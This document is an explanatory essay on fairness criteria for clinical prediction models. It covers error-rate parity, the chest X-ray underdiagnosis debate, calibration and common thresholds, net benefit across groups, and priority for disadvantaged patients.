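Equal opportunity is easy to implement. The developer can keep the same model and set a threshold for each group that makes sensitivity equal across groups. Equal error rates require two rates to match at once, and often no pair of thresholds achieves this. Hardt and colleagues' general solution has the software flag patients with middling scores at random, and it can also make predictions worse for the better-served group.

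### When nobody trusts the label

Both measures count errors against the recorded outcome, so they are reliable only if the records are. Feng and colleagues give the example of a procedure for which doctors have referred African American women too rarely. A model that predicts past referrals correctly will underestimate how many of these women need the procedure.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 white women and 100 of 1,000 Black women need a referral, and that doctors referred 90 of the white women and 60 of the Black women who needed one. A model that reproduces these referrals exactly has a sensitivity of 100% for both groups when measured against the records, but 90% for white women and 60% for Black women when measured against need. The model selects 9% of white women and 6% of Black women, so comparing selection rates shows a gap that does not appear in error rates calculated from the records.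 A hospital that required equal selection would have to flag more Black women.

The argument works only if the two groups need the procedure equally often. If Black women needed it less, the gap could be correct, and equal selection would send some of them for a procedure they did not need. Evidence of equal need must come from outside the distrusted records, such as from a survey that examines everyone. Even then, the extra women flagged under equal selection may not be the ones doctors overlooked.

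### The dispute over chest X-rays

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence of unequal detection. It examines triage, where software sets the order in which doctors read X-rays. A patient labelled with the wrong disease still sees a doctor, who may correct the error, but a patient labelled healthy goes to the back of the queue.

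The team used three public datasets: 371,858 images from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), 223,648 from Stanford (CheXpert) and 112,120 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (ChestX-ray14). They trained the same kind of neural network on each dataset and on all three combined, repeating the training five times from different random starting points. The network's only input was the images. One of its outputs was "no finding", meaning it detected none of the listed diseases, and the team applied the same threshold for this output to all patients. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled "no finding".

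In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis: the model reported disease less often in their healthy members. A model that was simply less accurate for these groups would have made more errors of both kinds, so the team concluded that the model leaned towards calling them healthy.

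In the NIH data, however, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the highest underdiagnosis rates among men and patients over 80, possibly because the sample of older patients was small and the hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying. The ranking also changed when they compared groups by predictive value. Among patients whom the model called healthy, women and young people were less likely to be ill than men and older people, because fewer of them were ill to begin with. The researchers still wanted equal underdiagnosis rates because, in their view, a model that misses a larger share of sick people in one group harms that group, even if the cause is that fewer of its members are ill.

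Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the make-up of the datasets could produce the same pattern. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on their race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. When groups differ this much in age and disease, a single threshold will generally give them different error rates.

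They also questioned the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. For "no finding", the software agreed only moderately with radiologists' own labels (an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and predictive value, of 0.76). If doctors had overlooked disease in some women, the labels would record those women as healthy in both the training and test data. A model that copied the doctors' mistakes would then agree with the labels and might show no gap, while one that detected the disease would appear to be wrong. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) raised similar objections.

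The point about labels is right in general, but it does not explain this result well. A fair model tested on such labels would appear to overdiagnose women, but the study found less overdiagnosis in the underdiagnosed groups. Age and prevalence are a more plausible alternative explanation.

The three critics and a colleague tested that explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021). They trained similar models on the Stanford and Boston data and set the threshold so that 20% of all patients with a finding would wrongly get "no finding". For Black patients the rate was about 3 percentage points higher at Stanford and 5 points higher in Boston. Black patients were younger on average, by 5 to 8 years at Stanford. The team then resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal numbers,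 similar ages and the same prevalence. The Stanford gap seemed to disappear, and the rates in Boston moved close to 20%.

The same correction did not remove every gap. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, sensitivity remained lower for Black patients in both datasets. At Stanford, the model was also worse at distinguishing Black patients with the condition from those without it, which a different threshold could not fix. Resampling cannot correct wrong labels. The team also did not test the gaps between insurance groups.

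Later work has added evidence on both sides. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) tested a newer kind of model, trained on images and text. In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. The pattern is therefore not limited to one type of network, but differences in disease matter most in comparisons between age groups.

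Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their models used race to detect disease. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that MIT researchers later found that such models do seem to use race, gender and age as shortcuts. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links part of the problem to how the images are taken and reports that mitigating these technical factors reduces underdiagnosis bias. If so, dataset composition does not fully explain the gap between groups, and developers can reduce it.

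Labels remain a serious weakness. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares the labels that different sources gave the same X-rays. Annotators who looked at the images settled on "no finding" for 121 of them (18.6%), while two annotators who worked from the written reports chose it for 16 and 20 (2.5% and 3.1%). This disagreement does not necessarily favour any group, but it is much larger than the racial gaps that Glocker and colleagues measured.

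On the present evidence, differences in age and prevalence explain much of the racial gap in "no finding", but not the gap in pleural effusion. The remedy depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that developers can correct for differences in age or prevalence by reweighting the data or changing thresholds, while wrong labels require someone to label the images again. The critics accept that the harm to a sick patient whom the model has classified as healthy could be just as great whatever the cause.

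### Mild and severe cases

Error rates can also differ because one group has more cases that are hard to detect. Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild cases, in men and women alike. If 80 of every 100 sick men have severe disease, the test finds 88 of them. If 40 of every 100 sick women have severe disease, it finds 74. Sensitivity is 14 points lower for women, although a man and a woman with the same severity have the same chance of detection. To equalise sensitivity, the hospital would have to lower the threshold for women, and a woman would then be more likely to set off an alert than a man with an identical scan.

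Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In one of their examples, the chance of repaying a loan depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier than the other. A score based only on wealth fails their test, and the lender must adjust the score by group to pass it, which they call "corrective discrimination". In another example, the best score relies on group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. They prove that the two situations can produce the same data on groups, scores and outcomes. An outsider who checks only those data can therefore find a gap but cannot tell which situation caused it.

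They answer that unequal error rates are a reason to investigate, not proof of unfairness. A defender of equal sensitivity can add that developers are partly responsible for improving the detection of mild disease. If a better test found 80% of mild cases instead of 60%, it would find 92% of sick men and 86% of sick women. The gap would shrink from 14 percentage points to 6, and both sexes would benefit without separate thresholds.

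This answer is persuasive when mild cases need treatment as urgently as severe ones, for example when an early cancer is easier to cure. It is less persuasive when mild cases get better without treatment. The original argument depends on sick patients having an equal need for detection, so if the women's missed cases are mostly harmless, a gap in sensitivity exaggerates the harm to them. A hospital could compare men and women at each level of severity, but it would need reliable records of severity and would have fewer patients in each comparison.

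### Combinations of groups, and small numbers

A model can pass separate fairness checks for race and sex and still work badly for some groups defined by both. Suppose it detects disease in 90% of sick Black women and white men, but in only 70% of sick Black men and white women. If the four groups have equal numbers of sick patients, it detects disease in 80% of sick patients of each race and each sex.

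Souligne and Subbian (2026) found a real case that comes close to this in *FairLogue*. Their model used 56 items from health records to predict whether patients would need surgery within six months of being diagnosed with glaucoma, an eye disease. The full cohort had 3,880 patients, and 726 of them had the surgery. The table gives the model's sensitivity on the test data.

| | Black patients | White patients | All races |
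|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Men | 72% | 45% | 56% |
| Both sexes | 69% | 61% | |

Sensitivity differs by 8 percentage points by race and 17 by sex, but by 33 between white women and white men. In an audit by race alone, the model would appear to serve white patients slightly worse, even though its sensitivity is highest for white women. Among Black patients, sensitivity is higher for men than for women.

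Souligne and Subbian then tested whether chance could explain the differences. They kept the model fixed, randomly shuffled patients' group membership 200 times and compared the resulting gaps with the real ones. After accounting for patients' other characteristics, they could not distinguish the real gaps from chance. They warn that this does not prove fairness, because the test has little power to detect bias when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome.

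Dividing patients by more attributes makes the groups smaller. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) tested a mortality prediction model on 4,400 intensive care stays, 494 of which ended in death. Combining five categories of ethnicity, two of gender and three of insurance gave 30 groups of 9 to 817 patients. Half of the groups had about five deaths or fewer.

The model's sensitivity was 80.5% for Black patients overall. It was 94.4% for Black women on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, and 40% for Black women in the "other" insurance category. But that last group had only five deaths, of which the model identified two, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 77%. One more correct prediction would have raised the figure to 60%.

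Searching many small groups for the worst result makes this problem more severe. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of detecting each death, regardless of group, and 15 groups have five deaths each. The chance that at least one of these groups shows a sensitivity of 40% or lower is about 59%. A rule that required equal sensitivity in every group would probably fail this model, even though its true sensitivity is the same in all of them.

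Al Noman and colleagues found false positive rates between 15.3% and 23.0% in four groups of white patients, each with 543 to 817 people. Each rate comes from several hundred survivors, so the spread is hard to attribute to chance. The sensitivities of the same groups ranged from 68.3% to 78.2%, but each group had only 41 to 101 deaths, so this spread could easily be chance.

Separate thresholds for so many groups are impractical. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who favour equal underdiagnosis rates, note that the number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of attributes and that nobody can estimate them accurately for small groups. People also describe their race differently as their age or circumstances change, so it may be unclear which threshold applies.

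Defenders of parity can reply that uncertainty about a small group is a reason to collect more data on it. Hardt and colleagues observe that under equal error rates, the penalty for predicting badly for a group does not shrink with the group's size, so a developer has a strong reason not to neglect a small one. Researchers more often leave small groups out. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues omitted groups of 15 or fewer, Souligne and Subbian omitted those under 20, and Al Noman and colleagues limited their main comparison to groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths. These cutoffs are sensible statistical precautions, but they exclude the patients researchers know least about.

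Rare diseases raise the same difficulty. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show this for uncommon findings on chest X-rays in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* They trained a model on a Vietnamese dataset and then changed only its thresholds for rare findings. They chose thresholds that maximized sensitivity for the worst-served group while keeping at least 5% of alerts correct in the data used to set them. The share of rare findings that the model missed fell from 47% to 27%, but the test set had only 56 such findings, and the 95% interval for the 27% figure runs from 8% to 40%. The comparison between men and women covers only the 49% of test images that had a usable record of the patient's sex.

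The improvement also created much more work, as alerts for rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays. When Pham and colleagues required at least 10% of alerts to be correct, the model produced 18.2 alerts per 100 X-rays and missed 31% of the findings. In the much larger Boston dataset, the 5% rule reduced the miss rate in the worst-served racial group only from 94.5% to 88.0%, while alerts rose from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 X-rays. Pham and colleagues conclude that no threshold is right for every hospital, and that developers should set the threshold with the clinicians who will answer the alerts.

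## The case for accurate risk estimates and the best decision for each patient

Equal opportunity compares the sick patients in each group, but nobody at the bedside yet knows who they are. A patient deciding about a test wants to know how likely the disease is and whether the test is worth having. Another view of fairness therefore holds that a fair model gives every patient an accurate risk estimate, and that the hospital then does whatever is best for a patient at that risk, even if error rates end up unequal between groups.

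On this view, the hospital has a duty to each patient individually. A woman who does not get the treatment she needs has a complaint even if the hospital fails men just as often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls such complaints non-comparative and leaves open whether they are strictly about fairness.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defended this view with examples mostly from criminal justice and lending. An expanded version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), applies it to diabetes screening. Let r be a patient's risk of having diabetes, b the benefit of early treatment for someone who has it, and c the cost of the blood test in money, time and discomfort. Testing brings an expected benefit of r × b and always costs c, so the patient gains from the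 test when

r > c/b

If early treatment is worth 50 times what the test costs, everyone with a risk above 2% should have the test. If the test's cost and the benefit of early treatment are about the same for every group, the best threshold is the same too. A hospital that used a higher threshold for women would be refusing tests to women who would benefit.

Using the same risk threshold for every group usually produces unequal error rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 adults in NHANES, the US health survey. At a recommended threshold of 1.5%, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would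 then miss screening that was worthwhile for them, while some white Americans would be screened when they were better off not being tested.

Requiring equal sensitivity leads to a similar result. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used a somewhat larger sample from the same survey. With a common threshold of 1.5%, screening would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7%, but would miss more cases among Asian patients, who have a higher rate of diabetes.

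This happens because error rates average over everyone in a group, including people whose risk is far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. In the clinic with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the model flags 90 of the 900 healthy women. If the clinic invited 900 more healthy women at very low risk and the model flagged none of them, the false positive rate for women would fall from 10% to 5%, but nothing would change for the women already there. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy that is best for each patient gives groups unequal selection rates and unequal false positive rates.

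Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the argument that requiring equal error rates pushes developers to improve their predictions. Using the Florida data on defendants, they deliberately made Black defendants' risk scores less informative by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them the same average score. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell until it equalled the rate for white defendants, but by then the scores ranked Black defendants by risk barely better than chance. This is a good objection to equalising false positive rates alone. A rule that also required equal sensitivity would probably have exposed the manipulation, because developers would identify fewer of the people who reoffend with less informative scores.

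The strongest objection to the common threshold is that it is only as fair as the information behind the scores. Suppose an extra blood test would divide the 1,000 women into 100 with a risk of 55% and 900 with a risk of 5%. Without the test, the model might give all of them a risk of 10%, which is correct on average. At a threshold of 20%, the hospital would flag none of them and miss 55 cases among the 100 high-risk women the test would have identified. This would happen even though the scores were calibrated and the threshold was the same for both sexes.

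Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A bank that looks only at applicants' postcodes, ignoring income and credit history, can have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy Black applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore ask for the most accurate estimates that the available data allow. A hospital that buys a finished model may not know what information the developer left out, and a gap in sensitivity could be its first sign of the omission.

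### Calibration as an ethical standard

People make decisions using the risk they are given. If a doctor tells a woman her risk is 30%, but women with that score actually have a risk of 15%, she may agree to an operation she would otherwise have refused. Calibration within groups prevents this kind of error, at least on average for each group.

If a model is not calibrated for each group, the same threshold can correspond to different levels of actual risk. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues left race out of their diabetes model, it underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for white patients. A nominal threshold of 1.5% then corresponded to an actual risk of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimate that under such a model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test and about 9% of white patients would have one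 they did not need. They acknowledge that using race also has drawbacks, since it may encourage the belief that racial groups are inherently different.

Calibration does not guarantee a single correct risk estimate for each patient. Paulus and Kent (2020) point out in *Predictably unequal* that an individual's risk can't be measured the way blood pressure can. A model estimates it from the outcomes of other people with similar features, and models that define similarity differently can give the same patient very different risks. For example, two models can both be calibrated for women and still disagree about a particular woman.

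### Coins and patients

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness, with calibration within groups as the exception. In his counterexample, everyone carries a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. The algorithm uses everything there is to know about each coin and applies the same rule to everyone, and no other algorithm could predict better. It is hard to see how it could be unfair to anybody.

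In this illustration, the people are divided between two rooms, with 100 in each. The results below are those expected on average.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on each coin | 80% for 60 people, 5% for 40 | 60% for 50 people, 40% for 50 |
| Coins that land heads | 50 | 50 |
| Predictions of heads | 60 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |

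The predictions violate equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal predictive value, although heads are equally common in both rooms. This result goes further than the impossibility theorems, under which the measures must conflict when prevalence differs. If a perfectly fair algorithm can fail a criterion, that criterion cannot be necessary for fairness.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply, written with three colleagues, which argues that predictions about people and coins are morally different. A patient's score comes from data about other people, whereas the label on a coin is a fact about that coin. The choice of which patients to study and which features to record may have favoured one group, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins might still be necessary for people. The reply shows that the coin example does not settle the matter for medicine.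 It is less clear that the reply justifies requiring equal error rates, because sensitivity can be lower for a group with milder disease even when nobody has neglected that group.

The coin example also differs from patient care because nobody in it needs a particular result. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have equal prospects of benefit or harm from a decision. In a hospital, this principle could support either side. If being sick justifies treatment, two sick patients should have the same chance of being flagged, which implies equal sensitivity. If the justification is the risk that doctors can know at the time, patients at the same risk should get the same decision, which implies a common threshold. Much of the dispute is about which justification to accept, and no statistical result can settle that.

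Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that even calibration is necessary for fairness. People do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Medicine may be a special case, though, because a patient may decide about surgery based on a predicted risk, whereas a job applicant rarely sees or acts on the employer's score.

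### Net benefit in two groups

Accurate risks are useful only if they lead to better decisions. Net benefit measures this by subtracting the harm of false positives from the benefit of true positives. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, give the formula as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

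where w is the odds at the decision threshold t, or t/(1 − t). The weight follows from the meaning of a threshold. A hospital that treats patients from a risk of 10% upwards accepts nine healthy patients treated for every sick one at that point. It therefore counts a false positive as one-ninth as bad as a true positive is good.

In the clinic, prevalence is 20% for men and 10% for women. For both sexes, the sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 10%. The table gives the results for a threshold of 10%.

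| Net benefit | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model | 0.151 | 0.070 |
| Treating everyone | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treating no one | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from the model over the better of these two | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| Using a perfect model | 0.200 | 0.100 |

For the men, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 1/9 = 0.151. For the women, it is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.070.

The model's net benefit is more than twice as high for men as for women (first row). But even a perfect model would have only half the net benefit for women, because half as many of them have the disease. Matos and colleagues expect net benefit to be lower when prevalence is lower, so a gap due to prevalence is not evidence of unfairness.

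The groups rank in the opposite order when compared by the model's gain over a simple policy. Treating every man would already do a fair amount of good, so the model adds only 0.040. Among the women, prevalence equals the threshold, so the harm of treating everyone exactly cancels the benefit, and all of the 0.070 comes from the model.

This second ranking can also change. If the same flags had come from a threshold of 20%, a false positive would count for a quarter of a true positive, and neither treating everyone nor treating no one would have a positive net benefit for the men. The gain from the model would be 0.140 for men and 0.058 for women. Net benefit works well for comparing two models on the same women, but a comparison between women and men mixes the quality of the model with how common the disease is, how bad a false alarm is, and what the hospital would do without the model.

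### A version for comparing groups

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, trace part of the problem to a term that the usual formula leaves out. A policy of treating no one has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it does most harm where the disease is most common. The missing term depends on prevalence, so it makes no difference when two models compete in one group, but it matters between groups. They put it back:

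subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

A group scores 1 if nobody has the disease, and 0 if everybody has it and nobody gets treatment. The factor λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues take its value from studies of the treatment.

Suppose treatment removes half of the harm in the clinic (λ = 0.5). With no treatment, the men score 0.800 and the women 0.900. With the model, they score 0.876 and 0.935, so both gain and the gap shrinks from 0.100 to 0.059. But if the clinic had previously treated everyone, the men would have started at 0.856 and the women at 0.900. The model would still have helped both sexes, but it would have widened the gap from 0.044 to 0.059. Whether a model reduces inequality therefore depends on the policy it replaces, and a claim that it does is incomplete without naming that policy.

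Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their models predicted each person's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer those with a risk above 15% to a diet and exercise programme. The table shows subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people.

| | White | Other | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
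| No one referred | 9,801 | 9,679 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
| Model with ethnicity as a predictor | 9,808 | 9,690 | 9,597 | 9,435 |

The model helped most where diabetes was most common. It reduced the gap between white and Asian participants by 48 per 10,000 (95% interval 32 to 66). Leaving ethnicity out of the model reduced the benefit to Asian participants by 32 per 10,000. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 per 10,000, but it did so by making both groups worse off, which someone looking only at the gap would have mistaken for an improvement.

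These figures are projections, since nobody received care based on the models. They assume that the programme prevents the same share of cases (58%) in every ethnic group, although the formula allows the share to vary. Asian participants made up 2.1% of the cohort and Black participants 1.6%, so their results are less certain. The measure also covers one disease at a time, and a group that does badly on diabetes may do well on another disease. Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness measures in research on clinical prediction models, and this was the only one that captured clinical usefulness. They think it is promising but want more testing.

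The net benefit for the whole population is the average of the subgroups' net benefits, weighted by group size. If there is enough care for everyone, a hospital can therefore use the best model and threshold for each group, and helping the worst-off group never lowers the population's net benefit.

### When there is not enough care for everyone

That harmony depends on what patients want from a prediction. Paulus and Kent consider someone deciding whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Overestimating the patient's risk leads to pointless treatment, and underestimating it leaves a real danger untreated, so patient and doctor both want an accurate estimate. Paulus and Kent call such decisions non-polar. They argue that an unbiased model is enough for these decisions and that questions of fairness between patients do not arise.

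In a polar decision, patients would always prefer one end of the scale. When hospitals ration organs or intensive care beds, a patient is better off with a high priority score, even if it is inaccurate. With involuntary commitment or screening for child abuse, people want a low score. The hospital still wants accurate scores to make the best use of limited resources, but its interest no longer matches each patient's. One patient's gain is also another's loss, so choosing between them requires some principle of fairness.

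Suppose the clinic has 170 specialist appointments for the 240 men and 170 women it flags, and only the flags to guide its choice. If it gives every appointment to men, about 113 sick patients see a specialist, because two-thirds of the flagged men are sick. If it divides the appointments equally between men and women, about 97 do. The first policy does more good in total but leaves 80 sick women without an appointment. Accurate predictions help the clinic estimate these outcomes, but they don't settle whether seeing 16 more sick patients is worth excluding every woman.

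Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found the same conflict in a model for lung cancer screening. Without a limit on scans, the model would select just under 5% of people, and it helped the most deprived fifth of the population most, by 5.0 per 10,000. They then capped scans at 3% of people and compared the most efficient ways of dividing them between deprived and less deprived people. The choice of division changed the overall score by at most 0.8 per 10,000, but changed the score of the most deprived by 4.2. Favouring the most deprived lowers the overall score only slightly, partly because that score includes their gain. If they are a fifth of the participants, favouring them lowers everyone else's score by about 2 per 10,000.

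Few people seem to want efficiency alone in such cases. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how to divide a budget for free rides to court between Black and white residents, in a scenario where Black residents live further away and their rides cost more. Only 19% chose the division that would keep the most people out of jail. The survey was small and not about medicine, but it concerned the same kind of choice.

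Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this limit and accept that policymakers might favour some groups when resources are scarce. They also accept that a single threshold may be wrong when costs differ between people or when one person's treatment affects others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose diabetes screening as an example because everyone could, in principle, have the test.

The line between polar and non-polar decisions can be hard to draw in practice. Paulus and Kent note that doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to set drug doses and to decide who joins the transplant waiting list. A patient needs the estimate to be accurate for dosing, but a patient who wants a kidney is better off if the estimate is too low. Staffing can also turn one kind of decision into the other. A sepsis alert is non-polar while nurses can answer every alarm, but it becomes polar on a busy night,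 when patients compete for the same nurse.

### Accurate about what?

Calibration depends on the recorded outcome, just as error rates do, and that outcome may reflect an injustice. Suppose two people from different groups each have a 2% risk of diabetes, but doctors diagnose 90% of cases in one group and only 60% in the other. A model trained on diagnoses would estimate their risks at 1.8% and 1.2%. If the threshold for testing is 1.5%, only the person from the well-diagnosed group gets a test. The model would still appear well calibrated when checked against diagnoses. Without a test, the second person is less likely to be diagnosed, so the next model learns the same error.

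Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed that this happens in real data. NHANES records whether a doctor has ever diagnosed participants with diabetes and also tests their blood. A model trained on the diagnoses alone underestimated true risk in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it used race as a predictor. The program that predicted healthcare costs instead of needs had a similar fault.

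Defenders of accuracy can reasonably answer that such a model is inaccurate and so fails their own standard. The remedy is a better label, like the one Chohlas-Wood and colleagues made by combining the diagnoses with the blood tests. But they could do that only because the survey had tested people whom doctors had overlooked, and hospital records usually don't include tests of such people. The problem also affects most of the alternatives, since 48 of the 63 measures that Matos and colleagues reviewed compare a model's performance with recorded outcomes.

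A better label does not help when the outcome is recorded correctly but is itself unjust. Paulus and Kent describe a model that predicts death in intensive care, which doctors might use to judge whether further treatment is futile. If patients from poorer areas go to hospitals that give worse care or withdraw treatment sooner, more of them die. A model that predicts this accurately could lead doctors to stop treating similar patients sooner, and those patients' deaths would then confirm the prediction.

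The relevant risk is the risk of death under good care, which the records do not contain. Neher and Wolfson can estimate outcomes without treatment because some comparable patients went untreated. Estimating survival under good care would likewise require comparable patients who received it, and groups that have received worse care have fewer such patients.

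## The case for giving priority to disadvantaged patients

A model can predict accurately and still direct help away from the people who need it most. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) describes a hospital that wanted to shorten stays. It planned to assign its few case managers, who help arrange discharge, to the patients predicted to go home earliest. If patients from poorer or mainly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, the case managers would go to richer, mostly white patients. The example draws on a real case at University of Chicago Medicine. The hospital's aim favours patients who already face fewer obstacles to going home, so the problem would arise even with correct labels and well-calibrated scores.

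Advocates of health equity focus on people's health rather than a model's error rates. They want everyone to be able to reach their full health potential, which may require more help for people who begin with worse health or face more obstacles. A model that helps every group equally leaves existing health gaps in place, and one that works best for the healthiest group widens them.

Pot, Kieusseyan and Prainsack (2021), in *Not all biases are bad*, call a gap in health unjust if it has unjust social causes, or if society could do something about it and does not. A difference in health between the richest and poorest people in a city is unjust because wealth gives nobody a moral right to better health. A difference between 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds is not unjust to the extent that ageing explains it, but it would be if older people received worse care. Pot and colleagues therefore defend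 deliberately distorting a dataset when this leads to more equitable decisions.

### Outcomes, performance and allocation

Rajkomar and colleagues put patients' outcomes first among the things a hospital could try to make equal. A model meets their weak standard if groups benefit similarly from it, and their strong standard if both groups benefit and the gap between them shrinks. Suppose 10% of richer patients and 20% of poorer patients suffer a complication. A model that cut these rates to 8% and 18% would meet the weak standard. To meet the strong one, it would have to help poorer patients more, for example by cutting the rates to 8% and 15%.

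Before a model is in use, a hospital can rarely know how it will affect outcomes, but it can check performance and allocation. Rajkomar and colleagues choose the performance measure according to the likely harm, and they favour equal predictive value where staff might learn to ignore alerts for one group.

A model that performs equally well for every group can still lead to unequal outcomes. Treatment may work less well in a group that researchers have neglected. And if a hospital equalised sensitivity by lowering the threshold of an intensive-care alert for African American patients, the extra false alarms might lead staff to dismiss alerts for these patients.

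Equal allocation means selecting patients from each group at the same rate, perhaps after adjusting for differences in illness. It suits cases in which nobody trusts the label, and it would have given patients from poorer neighbourhoods a proportionate share of the case managers. An advocate of equity might give them more than that, since these patients face longer stays.

In *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) argue that equality is often the wrong goal for medicine. Measures of equality assume that a treatment suits every group equally well. This is false for age, and insisting on the same treatment for a very old patient can neglect dignity and quality of life. They also warn that forcing a model to perform equally across groups can hide the reason for a disparity. In Singapore, Malay women with breast cancer had worse outcomes than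 other women. Researchers found that they were more hesitant, for cultural reasons, to seek examination and treatment, so doctors diagnosed them later. Encouraging earlier examination might bring these women to a clinic sooner, which adjusting a model's outputs would not do.

This is a good argument against treating sameness as the goal, but it does not establish how much priority a hospital should give, or to which patients.

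### How much priority

Suppose a hospital must choose one of four models for detecting a disease. It tests them on 100 sick patients from a richer area and 100 from a poorer one, and all four raise the same number of false alarms in each area.

| | Richer patients found | Poorer patients found | Total | Total with poorer patients counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 155 | 215 |
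| Model B | 88 | 66 | 154 | 220 |
| Model C | 80 | 73 | 153 | 226 |
| Model D | 76 | 74 | 150 | 224 |

A hospital that only wants to find as many sick patients as possible picks Model A. If it gives extra weight to the worse off by counting each poorer patient twice, it picks Model C. If it wants the best possible result for the worst-served group, a rule known as maximin, it picks Model D. If it wants to find as many sick patients as possible with a sensitivity of at least 65% for every group, it picks Model B.

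The result of the extra-weight rule depends heavily on the weight. Any weight between about 1.2 and 4 selects Model C, and a higher one selects Model D. Maximin requires no weight, but it can require large losses for richer patients to achieve small gains for poorer ones. Moving from Model C to Model D finds one more poorer patient but misses four more richer ones. Maximin resembles the difference principle of the philosopher John Rawls, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society.

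A minimum standard has a practical advantage because a regulator can publish it beforehand and check whether models meet it. But it does not address gaps above the minimum, and somebody has to set the figure. A minimum of 70% would select Model C, and one of 75% would rule out all four models. None of these rules is the same as equality. A fifth model that found 70 patients in each group would have no gap, but it would serve both groups worse than Model D.

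Google researchers measure priority with a score that estimates how likely a model is to perform better for groups in worse health (Schaekermann and Horn, 2024, *HEAL*). They used 5,420 cases to test a model that suggests diagnoses from photographs of skin conditions, and counted it as correct if one of its top three suggestions matched a dermatologist panel's diagnosis. The score was 80.5% across racial and ethnic groups and 92.1% across sexes. For conditions other than cancer, people over 70 had the worst health but the model did not perform better for them, and *Economic, ethical, and regulatory dimensions of artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports a score of 0.0% across age groups.

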